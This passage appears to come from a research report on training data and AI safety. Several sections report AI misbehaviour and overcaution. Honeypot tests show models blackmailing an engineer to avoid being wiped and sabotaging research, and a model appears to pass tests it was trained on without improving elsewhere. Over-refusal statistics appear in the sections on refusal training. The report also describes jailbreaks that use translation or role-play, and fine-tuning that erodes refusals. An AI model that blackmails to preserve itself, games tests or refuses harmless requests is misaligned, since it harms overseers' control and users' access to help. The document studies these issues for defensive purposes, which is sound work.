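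Repeating training text too many times makes a model worse than not repeating it at all. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. Larger models reached that point after fewer passes. With 1 billion tokens of text, the amount of Swahili in the example, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

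Those models trained only on repeated text. A multilingual model also trains on a steady supply of new English text, which slows overfitting. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text, including German, French and Swahili mixed with English. The best number of passes through the scarce text reached 15 to 20.

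In the example, the limit of 20 passes would give Swahili 2.2% of the training data, which corresponds to an α of about 0.56. Setting α = 0.3 repeats the text five times as often as that limit allows. The limit is uncertain for commercial models because the largest model in the study had 805 million parameters and the best number of passes fell as models grew.

Capping repetition avoids having to guess α. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) divides the training data as evenly as possible among languages but stops adding text from a language after a set number of passes through that language's data. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) sets the cap at six passes, which would give Swahili 0.67% of the training data.

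When a strict quality filter leaves little text, loosening it can work better than training repeatedly on what is left. Sedova and colleagues tested this on English web pages. After 30 billion training tokens, the model whose scarce data came from roughly the best 10% of pages had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the best 1%. A developer working with a small language has the same reason to loosen a filter, but doing so may also let in more harmful text.

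### Why scarce languages bring poorer text

For many languages, most of the available text comes from very few sources. *FineWeb2* (2025), the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb, covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model can learn grammar from these documents, but they contain few examples of how people insult each other, joke or ask for medical help.

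Much of the text is also in the wrong language. When a language is rare online, most of the pages that even an accurate detector assigns to it can be in other languages, just as most of the documents that harm filters remove are harmless. *FineWeb2* reports that contamination sometimes exceeds 90% for languages closely related to a larger one. It removed pages that contained none of the smaller language's characteristic words, which raised precision by almost 30% for some languages in a manual check.

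Developers can also be more selective with languages that have plenty of text. For *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, the developers kept the best 10% or 33% of documents in 20 high-resource languages but chose documents at random in all the others. Low-quality documents in those other languages were therefore as likely to be chosen as good ones.

### How safety differs between languages

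Early studies found that translating a dangerous request into a low-resource language often got around a chatbot's refusals. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of the best-known tests, MultiJail, on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

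Three models account for all of this gap. The rate in the low-resource languages was 17.4 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5 7.8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was less than half a point. Lee and colleagues say that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points. Their significance tests also look unreliable, because they report a 1.5-point gap for Qwen 3 as significant but not the 17.4-point gap for Llama.

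*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that tests based on free-form answers can make poor command of a language look like safety. If a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions in garbled Javanese, the answer may be harmless, but the model has not refused. An equal rate of unsafe answers across languages therefore does not prove that a model is equally good at refusing in each one.

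#### Korean and English

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* used 1,235 harmful requests in English and Korean, most of which used tricks such as role-play. Judges scored 14 models' answers from 0 to 100 based on how much dangerous detail they contained. Scores were about 10 points lower in Korean on average, the opposite of what we would expect from the early studies.

The tricks explain much of this. Their writers had refined them in English against American models, and they probably lost some of their effect in translation. When the team removed the tricks and asked directly, the average gap fell to 0.9 points. The closed American models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while the five open models complied 6 points more often. A platform that runs an open model therefore has more reason to worry about languages it has not tested.

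Models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often. But 12 of the 14 models gave less dangerous answers in Korean even when the team left out refusals, so over-refusal explains only part of the difference.

The setting of a request also mattered. Replacing American places and institutions with Korean ones lowered scores by about 4 points on average, but individual responses changed in both directions. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States, then planned one from China to Korea. Claude Opus 4.5 explained how to get an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused when the city was Incheon. Testing only translated American scenarios would miss such differences.

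### Whether safety training carries over

Safety data in smaller languages are scarcer than developers' descriptions suggest. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that claims of broad coverage often did not hold up when checked in a single language. Developers must therefore rely partly on safety training in one language carrying over to others.

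Training a model in English to avoid abusive language can also work well in other languages. In 2024, Xiaochen Li, Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach used direct preference optimisation to train models on English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. The share of toxic continuations from one small model, mGPT, fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages.

The evidence on refusals is mixed. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites a study that found models represent refusal in the same way across the languages they were safety-trained in. But more multilingual safety data can also make models less safe, as happened unintentionally in another attempt the review cites, which trained models on another model's responses to prevent multilingual attacks.

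*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared the internal numbers that models produce for harmful prompts. Within each language, literal translations and versions adapted to the local culture produced similar patterns, but both were only weakly related to the English patterns. This would explain why refusals learned in English sometimes fail in other languages, although the evidence is correlational.

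Training a model for a particular country does not reliably make it safer there. Of the four Korean models that Lee and colleagues tested, Solar Open gave few dangerous answers but refused about 19% of harmless requests, more than any other model. The other three, HyperCLOVA X, Kanana 2 and K-EXAONE, refused few harmless requests but scored above the median for harm. These models differ in many ways besides their Korean data, so isolating the effect of training data would require a controlled experiment. Researchers could give each copy of a model the same number of safety examples, in either English, translated Swahili or Swahili written by native speakers. They would then test every copy in Swahili and in a language that none of the examples used.

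### A toxicity filter for translation

Machine translation shows why a filter should fit the system's task. A translation system has to render an insult as an insult, because a moderator or a court may need to know what somebody wrote. The harm to prevent is added toxicity, which is abusive language in the translation that was not in the original.

Translation models learn from pairs of sentences that are supposed to mean the same thing. In 2022, Meta's No Language Left Behind project, which built a translation model for 200 languages, removed pairs in which only one side contained toxic words. For example, its filter would remove a polite English greeting paired with a Swahili insult. An ordinary harm filter would also remove pairs with the insult on both sides, but this one keeps them so the model can learn to translate the insult correctly.

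The method depends on equally good word lists in both languages. If the Swahili list lacks a common insult, a correct translation pair containing it will seem abusive only on the English side, and the filter will remove it. These errors are most likely in the languages that have the least text.

### Who rates the outputs

Post-training depends on people's judgements of which answers are better or safer. With only a few ratings per answer, researchers cannot tell whether a disagreement is a mistake or a real difference between groups. Three public datasets were designed to reveal such differences.

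*DICES Dataset* (2023) presents safety ratings of conversations between people and a chatbot. According to *SimBench* (2025), its larger part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, with an average of 72 responses per question. This is an unusually high number, but if half the responses come from each country, the two countries' ratings of a single conversation must differ by roughly 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Smaller differences can be detected only across many conversations, and comparisons by age or education within one country have even fewer raters.

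*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers more countries. Its 1,500 participants described how they wanted an AI to behave, talked with language models about subjects of their choice, and rated the answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) puts the number of countries at 75, but the British and American samples have 300 people each, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The effective number of countries is therefore at most 34, even if the remaining participants were split equally among the other 73 countries. All the participants spoke English, so the dataset cannot represent people who use a chatbot only in Hausa or Javanese.

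*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between model answers. Of its comparisons, 66% are in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. At least ten people rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The study found that a model's usual answers to a prompt are too similar for raters to express their preferences. If every answer to a question about caring for elderly parents puts personal independence first, a rater who puts family duty first cannot choose an answer that reflects that view. Recruiting more diverse raters is therefore of limited use unless the answers also differ. When the team had the model produce deliberately varied answers, alignment methods learned people's varied preferences better.

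### Averaging raters, modelling groups or setting one standard

When raters decide by majority vote whether content is harmful, the result can depend on whom the developer recruited. Suppose 10% of raters from group A and 70% from group B find a joke about group B harmful. With 80 raters from A and 20 from B, 22% of all raters find it harmful, so the joke is accepted. With 80 from B and 20 from A, 58% find it harmful, so it is rejected.

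Giving the groups equal weight produces 40%, so the joke still passes. Whether it should pass depends on whether the people a joke targets should have more say than others, which rating data cannot settle. Averaging is simple and limits the influence of a few unusual raters. It works best when people mostly agree and their disagreements are mistakes.

A developer could instead predict each group's judgement separately. This keeps the minority's view visible, but 30% of group B did not find the joke harmful, and a model of "what B thinks" would misrepresent them. The platform would also need sensitive information about which group each user belongs to. PRISM links ratings to individual profiles, so researchers can model people instead of groups, and *PRISM-X* uses this data to test personalised fine-tuning. Personalisation suits questions of taste and tone, but it makes little sense for a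 public post, which everyone sees, or for instructions that could injure a third person.

For those cases a platform needs one standard. A written rule treats users alike and gives them something to appeal against, but a rule drafted in one country can lead to wrong decisions about speech in another. Ratings from different groups can reveal such problems before the rule takes effect. Developers need to keep the individual ratings and information about who gave them, because averaging removes the disagreement.

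## Curated examples after pretraining

Developers can change a chatbot's behaviour after pretraining with very little data, in one early case only 80 examples. This works because a base model can already write many kinds of answer, and fine-tuning it on a few good ones makes similar ones more likely. Because models are this sensitive to fine-tuning, a few thousand bad examples, or even ordinary harmless ones, can also undo safety training.

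### Eighty answers in 2021

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, an early example from OpenAI, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) picked eight sensitive topics and wrote down how GPT-3 should treat each one. On human appearance, for instance, it should oppose unhealthy beauty standards. They wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered most or all of them in 40 to 340 words each. Ten of the questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", dealt with topics on which the model did badly. The other 70 were general, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing.

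They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these answers, and control versions on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Raters who did not know which model had written an answer judged the PALMS models' answers closer to the intended positions. The PALMS models' answers also had the lowest toxicity scores from Perspective API, followed by those of the control models and then the original models. The effect was greatest in the largest model, whose accuracy on most capability tests stayed within 1% of the original's.

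The PALMS data and the test were in question-and-answer form but the control passages were not, so some of the advantage may come from the format. Some biases also changed without disappearing. In sentences about Jewish people, the original models' most common words were derogatory or referred to the Holocaust. The fine-tuned models favoured "intelligence", which is also a stereotype.

### Teaching Claude to give reasons

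*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent and detailed tests that Anthropic ran on its Claude models. The tests used honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, the model is an agent with access to a company's email and the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or blackmail him. The other two test whether the model sabotages research or frames somebody for a crime.

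Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The team attributes this to a gap in its safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar role, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI systems in dramatic stories. As evidence, the team reports that Claude misbehaved much more often in the research scenario when the AI had a different name.

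The team then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets:

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with the right action and reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

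In each of the roughly 10,000 transcripts in the first set of near-copies, the assistant turned down an opportunity much like those in the tests. These transcripts helped surprisingly little. In many of them, the assistant ignored the opportunity and carried on with its task, so the transcript included no reason for the choice.

The team got answers with reasons by adding an instruction to the system prompt while generating the transcripts, then deleting it before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. In one resulting transcript, the assistant considers altering performance data, notes that this would falsify records, and decides to object through proper channels. The difference in results remained when the team cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the amount of data does not explain it.

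The advice data looked quite unlike the tests. In these chats, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, for example on how to settle a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies. (The post's introduction puts the resulting misalignment rate at zero, but its later figures imply about 1%.)

Varied and unusual situations did little to reduce misalignment unless the advice was also carefully written. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data.

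#### Behaviour outside the tests

Training on near-copies of a test can make the test useless, because the model may learn to pass it without behaving better elsewhere. This seems to have happened at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the honeypot. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, but a comparison of experimental versions of Sonnet 4 supports the same conclusion. On a broader automated assessment, the version trained on 3 million tokens of advice did better overall than either version trained on near-copies.

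The team also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters, none of them written to resemble the honeypots. In a separate comparison, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The result fits the finding by Tice and colleagues that text about well-behaved AI reduces misaligned choices. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which the experiments on rewritten pretraining data had not tested. But this reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so long training on coding or other practical tasks would be a harder test.

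#### Unused tools and varied system prompts

In another experiment, the team changed the context of its safety exercises but kept the users' messages the same. The original exercises were chats in which a user makes a harmful request, with a short system prompt or none. The team added descriptions of tools the model never needed and longer, more varied system prompts, some describing circumstances in which helping might be acceptable.

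Mixing these versions with the plain chats made the model improve faster on the honeypots. The post's introduction says this "substantially reduced" misalignment, while the detailed account calls the improvement small but significant. Because the tools and prompts changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Why variety helps a lesson carry over

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 refusals, all from plain chats. These examples fit the rule "refuse harmful requests" and the rule "refuse harmful requests in plain chats" equally well, so the model may behave differently once it has tools and a long system prompt. If 200 of the refusals come from conversations with tools, the narrower rule no longer fits. Training examples with unused tools can therefore teach the model that the presence of tools does not change the right answer.

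Reasons probably help in a similar way. "Do not threaten Kyle" applies to one email, but the reason behind it applies to many situations: it is wrong to coerce people with private information. An answer that gives the reason also trains the model on many words that would fit those other situations. This plausibly explains Anthropic's results, although the company says it does not fully understand why several of its methods work.

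Anthropic reported on its own models, mostly using its own tests and training data. It also tried many datasets and highlighted those that did best on the honeypots, so the lowest rates probably understate harmful behavior somewhat. That selection is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 15% and 3%. Anthropic warns that a score of 0% on these tests does not rule out harmful actions in other situations.

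### Refusals and harmless look-alikes

A model trained on refusals can start refusing harmless requests too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. The request is harmful because it is deceptive, but the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" also appear in it before the refusal, so the model can learn to associate them with refusing.

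To test this, the team used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open it legally and securely. A Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused only 3.6% of the harmless versions. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. It refused less often when requests were less similar to the originals.

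The natural remedy is to train on the look-alikes, paired with helpful answers. The team compared 248 of these with about 22,000 ordinary harmless instructions:

| Harmless examples used with the refusals | School maths problems refused | Harmless requests that sound harmful, refused | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| 22,000 ordinary instructions | 96% | 100% | 1% |
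| 248 matched look-alikes | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The look-alike examples worked far better with about a hundredth of the data, though the resulting model was somewhat less safe. But a chatbot that refuses 96% of school maths problems is unusually bad, so it is easy to outperform. Even after training on the look-alikes, the model refused most of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes its helpful answers from the model itself. It starts with harmless prompts that look like attempts to get around safeguards, such as role-play. The model answers each prompt four times, and the method keeps one answer that isn't a refusal. The method drops the prompts where all four answers are refusals, which are about 9% of the total. If the model's refusals, which make up 17.5% of its answers, were spread evenly over the prompts, this would happen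 to only 0.1% of prompts. The dropped prompts must therefore mostly be ones that the model refuses consistently, and those are probably the ones it most needs to learn from.

The wording of the refusals matters too. Kim and Kim's *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits refusals into a stock apology ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and the reason that follows. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, keeping the apology, the reason or both. When trained on both, Llama 3.1 8B properly answered only 39% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, and it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. It properly answered 71% when trained on the reason alone, and 80% when trained on reasons that named the particular danger.

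Dropping the apology had little effect on safety. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 harmless ones that sound harmful. Training on reasons alone would give 6,400 more people a useful answer, but the model would also comply with 40 more harmful requests. That is probably acceptable if the 40 answers contain insults, but it may well not be if they contain weapons instructions.

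This is probably because the stock apology is the same whatever the danger, so a model can learn to produce it whenever it sees a phrase like "blow up", whereas a reason depends on what the user is asking for. Placing the apology at the end of the answer also reduced over-refusal, which suggests that opening with it is particularly harmful.

### Choosing examples or adding more

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, tested whether choosing examples carefully works better than picking them at random. They start from a written safety policy and have a strong language model invent requests that would violate it. The model in training answers each request twice, once with the policy in its prompt and once without. The method then scores the request:

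s = average log p(answer without the policy) − average log p(answer with the policy)

Both probabilities are calculated without the policy in the model's prompt. If the model typically gives the tokens of its own answer a probability of 0.6 and those of the policy-guided answer 0.2, the score is 1.10. If the policy-guided tokens get 0.5 instead, the score is only 0.18, because the model already nearly follows the policy and has little to learn. The team keeps the requests with the highest scores and trains the model to produce the same token probabilities without the policy as it would with the policy in its prompt.

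Choosing requests this way instead of at random, with the same training budget, raised the share of attacks that Qwen2.5 7B resisted from 74% to 88% on one test and from 72% to 84% on another. The model complied with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones about equally often either way. Adding examples also helped, but going from 500 to 1,000 helped more than going from 1,000 to 2,000. For a company with a fixed budget, this is good evidence for selecting examples carefully before collecting more.

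The complete PolicyAlign method also caused less over-refusal than ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. The original model complied with 94.4% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 88.8% after PolicyAlign and 81.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model's score on a mathematics test stayed at about 54% with PolicyAlign but fell from 53% to 40% with ordinary fine-tuning. The two methods differ in more than selection, since PolicyAlign trains the model on its own answers, while ordinary fine-tuning used answers written by another model.

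### Narrow bad examples and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because the model produces harmful ideas in reply to innocent questions.

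Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when checking data by eye, did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice.

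The team suggests that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. On this account, making a malicious character more prominent is an easy way for the model to fit thousands of bad answers, but it also brings out that character's views on money, power and people. They found a feature in GPT-4o's internal activations that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

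The team also mixed good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The internal feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before any misbehaviour showed up in the tests.

About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the rate of misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to their original level. The model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so good data from another subject may suppress the wider misbehaviour without removing its source.

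#### How general the effect is

Later studies disagree about how easily emergent misalignment occurs. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. But in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues found it in every model they trained on bad advice, across three model families. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects. The effect is clearly real in some models, but a developer cannot assume that a given flaw in the data will or won't cause it.

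The examples also differ in how much damage they do. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the advice changed almost nothing. Removing the 20% with the most estimated influence lowered the rate to 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a guardrail rated most harmful had no significant effect.

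This method cannot yet be used as a check before training because it estimates influence from the answers of a model that has already become misaligned. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a list made for one model would protect another less well.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can also erode safety even when none of the examples are bad. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, two standard sets of everyday instructions and answers. They used versions with no safety-related questions. The models' compliance with 440 unsafe requests rose substantially in every case.

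Their results also show that a single measurement can be unreliable. The team trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through Dolly, one model complied with 73% to 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. If a safeguard appears to improve safety by five points in one run, the difference may therefore be due to the seed alone.

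The team tested whether the content of the fine-tuning data or the fine-tuning process caused the damage by keeping the questions and replacing the answers with ones the model had written. Fine-tuning on these answers did much less damage. Most of the problem therefore seems to come from differences between the original answers and the model's usual ones, which may also help explain why PolicyAlign preserved the original model's abilities so well.

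*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that after harmless fine-tuning, a model's internal representations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but had shifted towards compliance. This may be because training on thousands of examples in which the assistant always complies makes it more compliant in general. A harm filter would not prevent this, because the data contains nothing harmful to remove. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) confirmed that training data with no harmful content can still weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

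### Screening data before fine-tuning

The content of individual examples is a poor guide to how a dataset will change a model's behaviour, so researchers have started to build tools that predict these changes. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster uses the data and a description of the model to estimate the probability that a given kind of misbehaviour will increase noticeably.

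When asked directly, leading language models were bad at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The team's own forecaster reached 0.80 on models and datasets it had not seen. It has a language model read a sample of the examples and judge how consistently and how broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A simple formula then combines these judgements with how common that misbehaviour is after fine-tuning and how prone the model already is to it.

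With an AUC of 0.80, the forecaster still makes many mistakes. It was right about 70% of the time on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. In the original test, only about 22% of cases were harmful. If the forecaster's error rate is the same for harmful and harmless cases, it would catch 15 of the 22 harmful cases in every 100 and raise 24 false alarms.

The team also used the forecasts to choose which of 1,000 conversations to delete from UltraChat, an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. In all four models, training on the remaining conversations added less misalignment on multiple-choice tests than training on all of them. But the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number at random. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The forecasts look more useful for warning about a whole dataset than for choosing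 what to delete from it.

DataShield scores each fine-tuning example by how far it would push the model toward complying with harmful requests. It finds this direction by comparing the model's internal numbers for answers that comply with such requests and answers that refuse them. The team removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. The table shows the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of plain harmful requests.

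| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | All examples | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Screening helped every time but never restored the original level of safety. A rival method called GradSafe removed the same share of examples and usually helped much less, so the smaller dataset does not explain the improvement. Even after screening, models trained on Dolly carried out about half or more of the harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues think that all the examples contribute to the shift towards compliance, so removing a fifth of them would reduce the shift but not eliminate it.

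Stricter selection protected the models better. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the lowest risk scores, attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 37% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples. However, the riskier examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, so a company that wants its chatbot to handle such questions would lose much of the data it needs. The company can avoid that loss by instead mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, which restored refusals in the experiments by Minder and colleagues.

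## Machine-generated, propagandistic and planted text in corpora

A web crawl is too large for anyone to read in full, unlike a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples. Many pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, which adds a new snapshot roughly once a month, so two corpora built by the same rules a year apart contain different text. Publishers dispute what the archive may collect, and Common Crawl has publicly denied, in a reply to The Atlantic, that it scrapes paywalled articles or lies to publishers. Language models generate a growing share of the pages it can still reach, and some pages exist mainly to influence chatbots.

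### How much of the web AI now writes

In August 2026, about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, which sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. Before 2022 the share was close to zero. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

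AI text is about twice as common on English-only pages (32.8%) as on pages with no English (17.0%). It appears on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. It is most common (27.5%) on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and least common (11.6%) on the web's most central sites.

The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported a much lower figure, finding signs of AI authorship on 10% of the English-language pages in a July 2026 sample. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram, but with different settings. Pew's setting flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, while the other team's flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, so the other team's setting probably also picks up lighter editing. Pew did not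 correct for AI text the detector missed, but this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if the detector found only half of the AI text, Pew's 10% would become about 18%.

AI's share is higher among new pages. Pew found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cites the firm Graphite, which found that AI wrote 48% of new English articles within two years of ChatGPT's release and has written around half since early 2025. Even if AI's share of new pages stays flat, its share of all pages can keep rising as new pages accumulate alongside old ones that people wrote.

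Detectors are much better at estimating how many pages are machine-generated than at identifying which ones. Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with its developer's commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96% of pages. But both label most pages as human-written, so chance alone would produce about 90% agreement.

In English, Open Pangram finds roughly 72% of pages with AI text and wrongly flags roughly 4.5% of the others. If a developer used a detector with these error rates to clean 1,000 English-only pages, 328 of which contain AI text, it would remove 236 pages with AI text and 30 without. Of the 734 pages left, 92 (12.5%) would still contain AI text. In other languages, Open Pangram found only 36% of the AI-generated test texts. It also flagged 28.5% of the pre-2022 pages that combined English with another language, possibly because of the sites' templates. Using it as a filter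 would therefore remove a lot of human writing from bilingual communities, much as harm filters remove harmless text in minority dialects.

### Model collapse

A model trained on the output of earlier models can lose part of what those models learned from people. Researchers call this model collapse, and the simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. Draw n samples from a bell curve with variance σ², fit a new curve to the samples, draw n samples from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting, picks the curve under which the samples are most probable. The variance of that curve is

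σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the samples. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected value of σ̂² is only (n − 1)/n times the true variance. After t rounds, the expected variance is

σ² × ((n − 1)/n)^t

With n = 100, the curve loses 1% of its expected variance in each round, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds. (A few runs with unusually high variance pull this average up. The median run keeps only about 13%.)

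The table shows what this does to rare values, using the expected variance and assuming the mean doesn't change. Distances are in standard deviations of the original curve.

| Rounds | Expected variance left | Values per million more than 2 from the mean | Values per million more than 3 from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 45,500 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 90% | 35,500 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 61% | 10,100 | 115 |
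| 100 | 37% | 950 | 0.7 |

The rarest values disappear first, while the share within one standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to 90%. In a text corpus, the rare values would include minority dialects, small languages and mentions of unusual illnesses. Larger samples slow the loss. With samples of 10,000, about 99% of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concluded that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects. For an earlier version of the paper, they fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each successor on its predecessor's output. Perplexity on real text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Later models also produced some text that the first model never would have.

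The bell-curve exercise discards the original data after the first round, which real developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that adding synthetic data to the real data, instead of replacing the real data, prevented collapse. The bell curve shows why. If each round adds n = 100 samples to a pool and fits the curve to the whole pool, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/(nt²) in round t. About 98% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds, even though the original samples make up just 1% of the pool by then.

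Part of the disagreement was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. When an image model's error doubled over five generations and then stopped rising, one team called this collapse because the error had increased, while another denied it because the error had not kept growing. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all the real data, but that losing rare material is a genuine threat.

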